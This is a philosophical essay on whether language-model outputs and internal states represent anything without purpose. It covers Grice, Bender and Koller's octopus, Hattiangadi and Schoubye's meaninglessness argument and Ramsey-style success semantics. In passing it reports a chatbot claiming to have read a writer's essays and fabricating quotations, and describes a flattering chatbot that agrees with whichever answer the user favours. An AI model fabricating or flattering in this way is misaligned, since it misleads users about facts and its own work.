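# Whether a system can represent things if its sentences serve no aim

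## The question, and the kinds of purpose it could be about

A representation presents the world as being a certain way, and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Sentences, maps, fuel gauges and beliefs are the usual examples. Philosophers of language and mind have long asked what makes a mark, a sound or a brain state a representation, and many of their answers involve a purpose, such as a speaker's aim of telling somebody something or an engineer's aim of building a gauge that shows how much petrol is left. Language models, computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, are a new test case. They write sentences that readers easily understand, but people disagree about whether the models write them for any purpose. If they do not, it is unclear whether the sentences, or the states inside the model that lead to them, represent anything. If representation does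 need a purpose, a further question is what kind of purpose it needs and whose purpose it must be.

The sentence "The bridge is closed" might come about in any of these four ways. A clerk at a roads office says it to a driver about to set off. An ant wanders over wet sand, and its track happens to have the shape of those words. A language model that has learned only to continue text receives the opening of a news bulletin about flooding and produces the sentence as the next line. Another language model, connected to a road database and set to plan a delivery, looks up the route, writes the sentence in its working notes and then picks a different road.

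Almost everyone agrees that the clerk has represented a bridge as closed, and is wrong if it is open, but that the ant has done nothing of the kind. The two models fall somewhere in between, and people disagree about them largely because they disagree about what the clerk has that the ant lacks.

### Putnam's ant

The philosopher Hilary Putnam opens his essay "Brains in a Vat" (1981) with an ant crawling across a patch of sand. By chance, the line it traces looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam asks whether the ant has drawn Churchill, and he expects most people, on reflection, to answer no. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict anyone. So likeness is not sufficient for representation. It is not necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents the man but looks nothing like him. Putnam argues that even if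 the line had happened to spell out Churchill's name, it would not refer to him, so the shape of a word is not sufficient for representation either.

We can't tell from the ant example which missing ingredient matters, because the ant lacks several. It doesn't intend to depict Churchill, has had no direct or indirect contact with him, and doesn't belong to a community that uses his name. Putnam considers the missing intention and finds that it doesn't solve the problem. A person must already be able to think about Churchill to intend a picture of him, and we would still have to explain what makes that thought about Churchill.

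The ant is also easy to dismiss because its tracks are a coincidence. Suppose they spelled out sentences every day, and the ones about bridges kept turning out true. Nobody would put that down to luck. The philosopher John Haugeland makes a related point in *Semantic engines* (1981) about strings of symbols that obey formal rules. Nothing in the symbols themselves favours one reading over another, but most readings turn the strings into nonsense. Readings that turn them into true equations are rare, and Haugeland thinks finding one reveals a genuine connection between the symbols and numbers. A language model is more like the ant with the reliable tracks than like Putnam's ant, because it produces sensible English in bulk as a result of the English it learned from. We therefore can't dismiss its sentences as accidents of shape, though this may or may not be enough for representation.

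### Three things that might represent

When a system produces "The bridge is closed", what represents the bridge as closed could be the sentence, a state inside the system, or the system itself as a speaker. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, separate the debates about what a model's outputs mean, what content its internal states have, and whether it has attitudes such as belief. They have good reason to, since evidence about one need not carry over to another.

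In ordinary life, what a speaker means can differ from what the sentence means. Suppose a smuggler phones his partner and says that the bridge is closed, meaning that tonight's delivery is off. Philosophers call the sentence's usual meaning expression meaning, and what the smuggler means by it speaker meaning. The case is different when a parrot repeats the sentence after hearing it on the radio. The parrot produces an English sentence, but most people would think nobody is asserting it.

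The standing English meaning of "The bridge is closed" also leaves open which bridge is meant. The clerk's remark concerns the bridge that the driver is heading for. The flood bulletin may not be about any actual bridge, but that alone does not leave its sentence without content, where *content* is what a representation is about or what it presents as being the case. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that the name "Zeus" purports to be about something although there is no Zeus, and he suggests that the name may have a content that fails to pick anything out. Content can also differ when the thing picked out is the same. "The bridge is closed" and "The oldest crossing on the river is closed" may concern the same structure but present it differently.

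The remaining candidate is an inner state, a pattern of activity in a brain or a network. The clerk presumably believes that the bridge is closed, and she would still believe it if she kept quiet. Language models also have internal activity, which machine learning researchers routinely call representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, warn that the word usually has a weaker sense in that field, where it means an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. For most philosophers, a state that tracks something outside the system isn't yet a representation, because it also matters how the system uses that state. The question of whether a model represents anything is about the philosophers' notion.

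### Four kinds of purpose

"Purpose" is at least as slippery. The word can stand for any of four things.

An item's *function* is the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept it. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but evolution kept them for the pumping, so the thumping is a by-product. A heart has this function whether or not anyone wants it to pump blood.

An *assigned purpose* is what designers, deployers or users want a thing to do. Whatever its history, a stone becomes a doorstop when someone pushes it against a door, and it stops being one when they throw it back into the garden.

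An *own aim* is a goal that the system itself holds and that guides which outputs it produces. For example, a dog that wants to go out barks at the back door, and scratches if that doesn't work. Haugeland considers a related but more demanding condition, which he calls caring. The intuition is that a system cannot really mean anything unless it has a stake in what it is saying, so that its beliefs and goals matter to it. He thinks part of the inquiry is to find out whether machines could have such a stake, and he does not assume that they must lack one.

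A *communicative intention* is a speaker's intention to get a hearer to think or do something by recognising that intention. When the clerk tells the driver that the bridge is closed, he comes to believe it because he sees that she is trying to get him to believe it. She could also stop him by parking a lorry across the road, but that would work whether or not he guessed why the lorry was there. The dog at the door has an aim and may well get what it wants, but it is doubtful that it intends its owner to recognise an intention.

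All of these kinds of purpose lie behind the clerk's remark. English speakers keep using that form of words because it is useful to them. The roads office employs her to pass on such news, she would like the driver not to waste an hour, and she intends him to recognize that she is telling him something. These purposes usually occur together in conversation, so everyday examples are poor at showing which of them representation requires. Language models are a better test because some of these purposes may be present in them without the others.

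If one crosses the kinds of purpose with the things that might represent, the slogan "representation needs a purpose" turns into twelve different claims.

| Purpose required | For the sentence | For an inner state | For the system as a speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | A community keeps using such sentences because of an effect they have | Evolution, learning or training kept the state for an effect it has | Some history of selection or training shaped the system to inform others |
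| Assigned purpose | Somebody puts the sentence to use, as on a road sign | A designer or user makes the state stand for something | Somebody deploys the system to make statements |
| Own aim | The producer of the sentence has a goal that the sentence serves | The state helps to guide the system towards a goal it holds | The system makes statements in pursuit of a goal it holds |
| Communicative intention | Somebody uses the sentence intending a hearer to recognise what they are trying to get across | The state depends for its content on such an intention | The system itself has such an intention |

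Some of these claims are much harder to believe than others. People have beliefs they never tell anyone, so it would be odd to require a communicative intention for every inner state. A sign on a barrier has no goals but is still about the bridge, so a sentence can be about something even if the object carrying it has no aims. This example is consistent with the weaker claim that *somebody's* purpose must lie behind the sentence, since a road crew put the sign there.

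An argument can easily start with a premise about one cell of the table and draw a conclusion about another. A critic might argue that a language model's sentences are meaningless because the model has no intentions. The premise, if true, shows that the model doesn't mean anything by its sentences. The conclusion also requires that a sentence get its meaning only from an intention of whatever produced it, which is a substantial theory of meaning. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they argue that a model means what it says because training gives its inner states a function. A system might have inner states that represent things without meaning anything by its sentences.

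### Borrowed aboutness

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. In *Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland point out that a belief can be about icebergs, though an iceberg is not about anything. The term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something, and is easily confused with intention in the everyday sense. An intention to finish an article by Friday is about the article, so it has intentionality, but so do beliefs and desires. Speaks stresses that intentions are just one example among many. The definition of intentionality therefore doesn't require anyone to act on purpose, so the claim that purpose is necessary needs a separate argument.

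The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that intentionality belongs to all mental phenomena and to nothing else. Words, maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples, since they are about things but are not states of mind. The best reply, according to Speaks, is to distinguish *original* intentionality, which a thing has in its own right, from *derived* intentionality, which it has only because someone interprets or uses it. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank because engineers built it, and drivers read it, that way. Haugeland gives smoke signals and writing as cases of borrowed meaning. He remarks that a book pays no attention to what is written in it, which is one reason why people credit the author with saying it. He contrasts the book with an imaginary perfect robot that would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when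 it met evidence against them, all of which would suggest that the opinions were its own.

A map has only derived intentionality, because its content comes entirely from the people who make and read maps. It still represents the roads, and it is wrong about them if it leaves one out. We can therefore ask whether a model's sentence represents anything separately from whether any of its content comes from the model. Someone could hold that the sentence does represent something but that none of its content comes from the model, in which case the purposes that matter might all be human ones.

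Not every representation can get its content from an interpreter, because the interpreter's own thoughts would then need an interpreter, and so on without end. Speaks reports that most recent theorists locate original intentionality in thought, and so they have put most of their effort into explaining how inner states get their content.

### Why error matters

Mercury rises with temperature and spots on the face go with measles, but philosophers do not usually count correlations like these as representation in the full sense, because they leave no room for mistakes. Feser (2010) recounts this point as made by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who called such things natural signs. If a faulty doorbell rings when nobody is at the door, the ringing is a natural sign of whatever caused it, not of someone pressing the button, so it cannot be wrong.

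Landau and Keren use an example about dogs to show how serious the problem is. Suppose a person's brain enters a certain state whenever she sees a dog, and one evening, in bad light, a horse triggers it. She seems to have mistaken the horse for a dog. But if a state is about whatever causes it, then this one is about dogs or horses in bad light, and she has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection, called it the disjunction problem, because the state's content becomes "this or that", with each cause added to the list.

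*Misrepresentation* thus requires a standard that something fails to meet, and a failure to correlate is not enough. Puddles usually follow rain, for example, but a puddle from a burst pipe does not get the weather wrong. Millière and Buckner think the capacity for error separates a representation from a mere causal effect or a reflex.

The most general reason for thinking that representation must involve purpose is that purposes are a familiar source of standards. A corkscrew, unlike a pebble, can fail because it is for something. Theories based on function use this idea to explain error, by appeal to what a state is supposed to detect. But a standard of success is not automatically a standard of truth. A heart that stops pumping has failed without misrepresenting anything. The clerk's warning might do all she wanted, by keeping the driver at home, and still be false. Anyone who bases representation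 on purpose has to explain how a purpose produces conditions under which something is true, and not only conditions under which it works.

### How developers make language models

The systems used as the test case differ in ways that bear on what their sentences could be for. All of them start from a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner describe how developers train such a network to write. The developers collect text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be". The loss measures how far the prediction was from the real continuation, and an algorithm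 adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this many times produces a *base model*. To generate text, a program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text.

That is how the flood bulletin gets its line about the bridge. The line is a probable continuation of bulletins like that one. No step of the procedure involves checking on a bridge, and nobody needs to have a use for the result. The line still affects the words that follow, because it becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

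A *fine-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further. They usually begin with examples of prompts and good responses, which teach the model the format and norms of conversation. Then they use human rankings of its responses to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Developers also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering, often by using a program to check the answers and rewarding the correct ones. So later training can reward a model for answering correctly, whereas a base model's training only compares its output with the next words in existing text.

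A *language agent* consists of a model, tools, databases, and a program that connects them. The program gives the model a task and a description of the tools. When the model writes a command, the program executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is done. In the delivery example, the sentence about the bridge enters the text after a database lookup and makes a detour more likely at the next step. But a person set the task, and it is disputed whether the task becomes the agent's own aim.

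Descriptions of training can easily be mistaken for descriptions of aims. The loss is a measure that developers apply to the network while they adjust it. It does not follow that the finished model wants to predict text, or that predicting text is all it does. Millière and Buckner call the second inference the redescription fallacy, and compare it to confusing what shaped a system with a complete account of what the system does.

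### Five answers

Philosophers have developed five main answers to the question of what representation requires. Some concern sentences and others concern inner states, so a person can hold more than one of them.

- Words mean something only through a speaker who intends a hearer to think or do something by recognising that intention.
- Only a system that can act has beliefs, so a system without that capacity has no view of the world for its sentences to express.
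- A function is purpose enough: a state or a sentence can represent because of what selection, learning or training made it for, whether or not anyone intends anything by it.
- Words bring their meaning with them from the community that uses them, and a system that takes over the words can take over the meaning too.
- Inner structure is enough, provided that a system's states mirror the relations among the things they stand for or play the right role in inference.

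## The view that words mean something only through a speaker's intention

The clerk at the roads office wanted the driver to learn from her that the bridge was closed, while the ant on the sand had no such aim. Some philosophers think this difference explains why her words have a meaning and the ant's track has none. Their view developed from a short article by the philosopher Paul Grice about what people mean by what they say and do.

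### Grice on speaker meaning

Grice (1957) begins *Meaning* by distinguishing two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots can't mean measles if the patient hasn't got measles, and Grice calls this kind of meaning natural. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus isn't full. Grice calls this second kind of meaning nonnatural, and he wants to know what it consists in.

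Grice doesn't think that a reliable link between a sign and a belief is enough for meaning. People who put on a tail coat are often about to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them will conclude this, but they aren't saying so by putting on the coat. He therefore looks at what the person producing the sign intends, starting with a simple proposal and adding to it as counterexamples come up.

Grice argues that to mean something, a speaker must do more than intend an audience to believe it. A man who leaves another person's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to believe that its owner is the murderer. But he hasn't told the detective anything, and his trick depends on the detective not guessing his intention. So Grice adds that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the first intention. These two intentions are still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with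 the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead. He lets her know it without telling her, because the head would convince her whatever she thought about his intentions.

Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being overfamiliar with Mrs X. It would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would have little effect unless he took the artist to be informing him of something and not just doodling. With the drawing, his recognition of the intention helps to produce the belief. If the clerk means that the bridge is closed, then on Grice's analysis she has three intentions:

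1. She intends the driver to believe that the bridge is closed.
2. She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends his recognition to be part of what leads him to believe it.

Orders and requests have the same structure, but the intended effect is an action. A policeman who stops a car by waving at the driver means something by the wave, but one who stops it by standing in its way doesn't mean anything by standing there. The audience must also have some control over the effect, so that recognising the intention gives them a reason to respond. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is an attempt to make him blush. The grunt still has no meaning, because recognising the intention causes him to blush without giving him a reason to.

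All of this concerns what a speaker means. As a first attempt at explaining what words mean in general, Grice suggests that their meaning comes down to what people intend to bring about by using them. He developed this idea in later papers. In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes it, speakers' intentions explain what sentences mean on particular occasions, and those meanings explain what the sentences mean in the language.

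This makes English depend on its speakers' intentions, but it doesn't obviously make each English sentence depend on the intention of whatever produced it. Grice discusses a similar case, a traffic light. He is inclined to say that a change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he finds it very unnatural to say that anybody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. He concludes only that there is some sort of reference to somebody's intentions. A language model's sentence could be like the red light, with many people's intentions behind signs of its kind even though nobody meant anything by this one. Showing that the sentence is meaningless would require a stricter principle than Grice's.

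### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make an argument about language models that centres on communicative intention. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page and movements of the mouth, its form. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that *e* can be used to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. The intent concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants someone to open.

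Bender and Koller distinguish the relation between expressions and speakers' intents from conventional, or standing, meaning, which stays the same across all uses of an expression. The relation *C* ⊆ *E* × *S* pairs each expression with its standing meaning *s* in a particular language. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent. The listener works out the standing meaning, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to infer the intent. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither relation, and they illustrate the claim with a story.

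Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is brilliant at spotting statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O may pass as B while A only wants to chat about her day, because small talk needs to be little more than coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and couldn't build the device, but it can send the sort of praise B sent after similar messages. A may well find this reply meaningful, though Bender and Koller say that she alone supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has picked up a couple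 of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. To help, O would have to connect her words with actual sticks and bears. It can't, so its reply would reveal that it isn't B.

The story is meant to show that learning patterns in form, however well, doesn't supply the connection between words and the world, and that a conversation can seem fine when only one party is making sense of it. It has proved a poor guide to how useful language models would be. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied with a useless taunt. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, the philosophers Stone and Stojnić (2026) quote the journalist Ezra Klein's account of asking GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and his children are now enrolled in one. This doesn't refute Bender and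 Koller, because their claim covers only systems trained only to predict text, and chatbots like GPT-5 have further training. A useful answer also doesn't prove that the system understood the question.

The octopus also has purposes, since O wants company and sends messages to get it. O even intends A to believe that she is talking to B but, as with the handkerchief, this works only if she doesn't recognise the intention. And O can hardly intend to tell her anything about coconuts if it can't think about them. So a system could use sentences to pursue its own aims without having the communicative intentions that Grice describes.

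It is less clear that O's messages are meaningless. In Bender and Koller's description, A interprets them using the conventional meanings of the English words. This suggests that the messages mean something in English, even if O doesn't know what they mean.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Bender and Koller. Their argument is short:

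1. The outputs of a language model have literal meanings only if the model has certain communicative intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Defenders of this view argue that intentions are needed because the same words can be used to say different things. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Which one Sita has used seems to depend on what she intends to say. If she knew that the thing was one or the other but not which, it would be odd for her to say the sentence.

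The words can also leave open who or what a sentence is about. Take "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita can only see distant things with her red glasses on, we will naturally think that Sita was wearing them. Other background information could suggest that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses, or that Sita was wearing Maya's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can determine which of these was said.

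"Malik is quite tall" is true or false only relative to some group, though "tall" isn't ambiguous between unrelated meanings. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, which is tall for a boy of his age but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention generally determines the group, but they allow an exception when a model's "tall" relies on what the user has already written.

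These examples may show that intentions are needed to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, but they don't show that unambiguous words are meaningless when a model produces them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to close this gap by arguing that every word is in the same position as "bat". A word is only a string of sounds or marks, and could have meant anything. Conventions give it a meaning, but they are arbitrary and vary between places and times. In Canada "boot" is a kind of footwear, while in Britain it can also be a car's luggage space. If Sita says, "There is something in the boot," her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. The same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so some intention must always connect them to the conventions of one.

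Speakers still can't make words mean whatever they like. Sita can't use "boot" to mean the trunk of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to recognise what she intends. On this account, meaning therefore requires both intention and convention.

If the conclusion is right, it is puzzling that people learn so much from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning themselves. Someone who found "A bat is stuck in the window" in an ant's trail would automatically read "bat" as either the animal or the piece of sports equipment, but would admit when pressed that the trail meant nothing. She would be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. They call the meaning she attributes to the trail *ersatz meaning*.

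The same pretence can be useful with a chatbot. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user takes "bat" to stand for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. On this account, the model's word had no meaning for him to discover, so he has simply picked the reading he is most likely to learn from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do this themselves when they cite ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys.

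Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account makes it hard to explain how a chatbot's sentences can be false. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which ChatGPT claimed to be reading every word of her essays and then quoted lines that weren't in them. They argue that calling these claims false presupposes that the sentences say something. If the outputs have only ersatz meaning, ChatGPT's sentences did not misrepresent her essays, and the only false claim is one that Guinzburg pretended to find in the outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that such outputs mislead people, but it is a serious drawback that they can't call a fabricated quotation right or wrong in itself.

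### Whether convention and context can settle the meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond to the objection that the surroundings can settle which meaning "bat" has. Suppose a cricket bat is stuck in a broken window, and everyone can see what it is except Sita, who takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners will naturally think she is talking about the cricket bat. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people, once they know what she had in mind, to judge that what she said was false. So the context is good evidence of what a speaker means, but it doesn't give her words their meaning.

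Stone and Stojnić think that this view overstates the role of intention, and they point to slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. She has said something false, and she will lose the point even if everyone can tell that it was a slip. Yet she didn't intend to use the word "rats" at all.

Stone and Stojnić explain the slip with a standard model of how people produce speech. The speaker's idea activates a word in her mental store of words, the activation spreads to related words, and the most active one, which is sometimes the wrong one, is selected for pronunciation. On their view, the selected word is the one she has uttered, whatever she intended, and it has its conventional meaning.

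This explanation also fits Sita's mistake about the cricket bat. She was thinking of an animal, so she selected the word for the animal. Her case is therefore evidence against letting context decide, but it doesn't favour intention over selection. The two accounts give different answers when a speaker intends one word and selects another, and in that situation the quiz example supports Stone and Stojnić.

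They also give a case in which the intention behind a whole message is missing. A doctor means to text his child about a school test but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. The nurse is wrong about what the doctor had in mind, but it would be bizarre, they say, to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

They explain what pronouns refer to by appealing to rules of language. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Phil if her poke is a response to the tickling, and she pokes Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. On their theory, the way the clauses connect makes one person more prominent, and the pronoun picks out the most prominent person who fits. The best evidence is a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships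 her." Readers hear this as a mistake about Reagan's sex. Taking "her" as Thatcher would be much more sensible, and the speaker may even explain that he meant Thatcher, but the sentence still sounds wrong. That would be hard to explain if intentions fixed what pronouns refer to.

The rules don't completely settle what the sentence about Sita and Maya means, though. The remark about the glasses could explain how Sita saw so far or describe how Maya looked, and who the pronouns refer to depends on which it does. The surrounding text often settles this, for example if a user has just asked how Sita could see anything at that distance. If a model produces the two sentences with nothing around them, there may be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses, but they still mean that Sita saw Maya from a distance. A sentence can leave something undecided and still have meaning, so Hattiangadi and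 Schoubye need their more general argument about "boot".

Slips and misdirected messages don't defeat that argument on their own. The contestant and the doctor both intended to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this was enough to make English conventions apply to their words. But Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program. We count the program's outputs as chess moves because its designers made it obey the rules, although it doesn't intentionally follow them. The comparison makes it plausible that a sentence can have meaning even if whatever produced it had no such intention. But people built the program to play chess, so the comparison doesn't show that there can be meaning without any purpose at all.

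Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that words can be meaningful because of somebody else's intention. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, they say, because it preserves a text that Carson wrote with communicative intentions. They don't extend this to language models, which write new text, and they also reject the reply that a model can borrow meanings by deferring to the community whose language it learned. But a user's intentions may be present even when the text is new. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of a person who has a model draft an email for him. A strict follower of Grice could treat the model as that person's instrument, and then the email may express his communicative intention rather than the model's.

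A compromise is possible. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), suggests that communicative intentions may be one source of meaning, but not one that language models draw on. If so, an intention could help settle what Sita's pronouns refer to, while the conventions of English would be enough to give meaning to a sentence produced without such an intention.

### Whether models lack communicative intentions

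Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that a speaker have what they call implicit attitudes, because a child can speak without any concept of convention or communication. For example, Sita has an implicit intention to say that an animal is stuck in the window if her thought about the animal explains why she says so. They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even these attitudes.

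One problem is that the tokens in a model's input are often only pieces of words. But human listeners face a similar problem, as Stone and Stojnić point out. Speech is a continuous stream of sound, and "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it", so listeners have to infer where each word begins and ends. Later processing can recover the words even when the input doesn't mark them, and this recovery is what matters.

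Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This was true of early systems such as word2vec, which gave each word one fixed vector. Stone and Stojnić explain that current models start with a fixed vector for each token, then adjust it to the surrounding text. Models learn to adjust the vector for "racket" one way near words like "tennis" and "serve", and another way near words like "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses. This removes one argument for the claim that models lack the relevant intentions, though telling two senses apart isn't the same as intending one of them.

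Another argument is that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have must be about tokens. This comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against, which is to assume that a model does nothing beyond the task it was trained on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the same kind of network can learn from recordings of brain activity or the structure of proteins, and has no way of knowing which it is processing. But the fact that a network could have learned about something else doesn't show what it has learned from English.

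They also contrast what happens in Sita and in a model when someone asks the way from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in New York, to New York University. Sita understands the names, remembers which train goes there and says so. The model repeatedly calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks one partly at random. This comparison isn't quite fair, since it describes Sita in terms of beliefs and the model in terms of arithmetic. A description of Sita's brain cells wouldn't mention Jackson Heights either. The randomness is a better reason to doubt that the model has an intention, because a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different runs, which is some evidence that it has no settled intention to convey one thing. But engineers can turn the randomness down to zero, and few people would say that doing so gives the model an intention.

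So it doesn't follow from training on text that models have no communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić still think that today's chatbots probably lack them, because of the later stages of training. Developers tune a chatbot to produce text that scores well on a reward model, a learned measure of what human raters prefer. Nothing guarantees that the reward model consistently gives higher scores to texts that convey any particular claim. Suppose a user asks which of two claims is right and says he thinks it's the first. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's the first" when the first is right, and "Yes, it's the second" when the second is. The chatbot seems to favour the word "yes" whatever that word conveys. The raters are also not the person in the conversation, and it's hard to see what would correspond to Grice's requirement that the audience be moved by recognising an intention.

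Other philosophers disagree. Stone and Stojnić report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires, but object that the two don't say what its communicative intentions would consist in. Experiments may show that some models pursue goals, but a system can have goals without intending anyone to recognise what it is trying to say, as the octopus illustrates.

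Much of this dispute depends on how demanding an intention has to be. If a communicative intention must satisfy all three of Grice's clauses, chatbots probably don't have any. But then, as Leighton notes, a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie probably doesn't either, and it's hard to believe that her word is meaningless. She can have the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. By that standard, though, a model would also have communicative intentions if it had inner states about bats or trains that explained what it wrote. The fact that it learned from text doesn't settle whether it has such states.

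## The view that only a system that can act has beliefs

A state inside a model may explain why it wrote a sentence about a train, but that alone doesn't make the state a belief about trains. Some philosophers think the state would also need the right connection with action. Ben's belief that his train leaves at six will send him to the station if he wants to catch it, but keep him at home if he wants to miss it. Because what a belief leads people to do always depends on what they want, these philosophers conclude that only something with desires can have beliefs. On this view, a language model that wanted nothing would have no beliefs for its sentences to express.

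Beliefs and desires are both about ways the world might be, but they fail in different ways. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, a belief is false if the world isn't as the person believes it to be. A desire is unsatisfied if the world doesn't come to be as the person wants. Theories that start from action are attempts to explain what makes beliefs true in terms of what satisfies desires.

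### Ramsey's chicken

The idea goes back to a few sentences by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), part of a symposium with G. E. Moore. Ramsey imagines a chicken that stops eating a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. The chicken has no words for poison, but Ramsey suggests that its behaviour is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. More generally, if some actions are useful exactly when *p* is the case, we might call them a belief that *p*. The belief is true if the actions are useful.

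This allows for mistakes. Suppose something else made the chicken ill, and the caterpillars are harmless. The chicken is going hungry next to good food, so its behaviour isn't useful and its belief is false. But Ramsey's test gives the belief rather vague content. Avoiding the caterpillars would be just as useful if they had dangerous spines, so the belief seems closer to "these are bad to eat" than to "these are poisonous".

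It is also unclear what the behaviour has to be useful for. If it must help the chicken get what it wants, the chicken needs desires. But if it only has to help the chicken survive, a function that evolution gave the behaviour might be enough, and the chicken wouldn't need aims of its own.

Ramsey doesn't offer this as his account of human belief in general. He prefers to discuss beliefs that people put into words, which he takes to consist of words together with a feeling of belief. But he thinks these beliefs also matter mainly because of their effects, and he ends by defining a sentence's meaning by the actions that asserting it would lead to or, more vaguely, by its possible causes and effects. The difference is important for language models because when a base model writes "The bridge is closed", the sentence affects the words that come next but may not lead to any action.

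### Success semantics

Around 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's remark into a theory of all beliefs, now known as success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's definition, which says that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action caused by the belief and a desire will fulfil that desire. This must hold for any desire the belief might combine with. Dokic and Engel include the same requirement when they state the principle in *Ramsey's Principle Re-situated*.

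Suppose we want to know what one of Nadia's mental states represents. When she wants to check her passport's expiry date, the state leads her to open her desk drawer. She will succeed if the drawer holds either the passport or a photocopy of it. So this action alone doesn't settle which of the two she believes is there.

When she wants to keep the passport away from her small son, the same state leads her to lock the drawer. This would fail if the drawer held only a photocopy, because her son could still get hold of the real passport. When she is packing for a flight, the state leads her to tip the contents of the drawer into her bag, which will get her through the airport only if the passport is among them. The condition that makes all three actions succeed is that her passport is in the drawer, so this is what she believes.

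Now suppose her husband has moved the passport to a suitcase. Nadia still goes to the drawer when she wants it and fails to get it, so the theory counts her belief as false. It gives this result even though the state no longer correlates with where the passport is, which is an advantage over theories that appeal only to correlation.

If Nadia had no desires, her state wouldn't cause any actions, and she would have no aims for it to help or hinder. The theory then couldn't give it a truth condition. But the definition concerns what a belief *would* cause, so Nadia can have beliefs that she never acts on. She might know the date of a battle and never need it. The theory only requires that she would use the date if she wanted to, for example, win a quiz.

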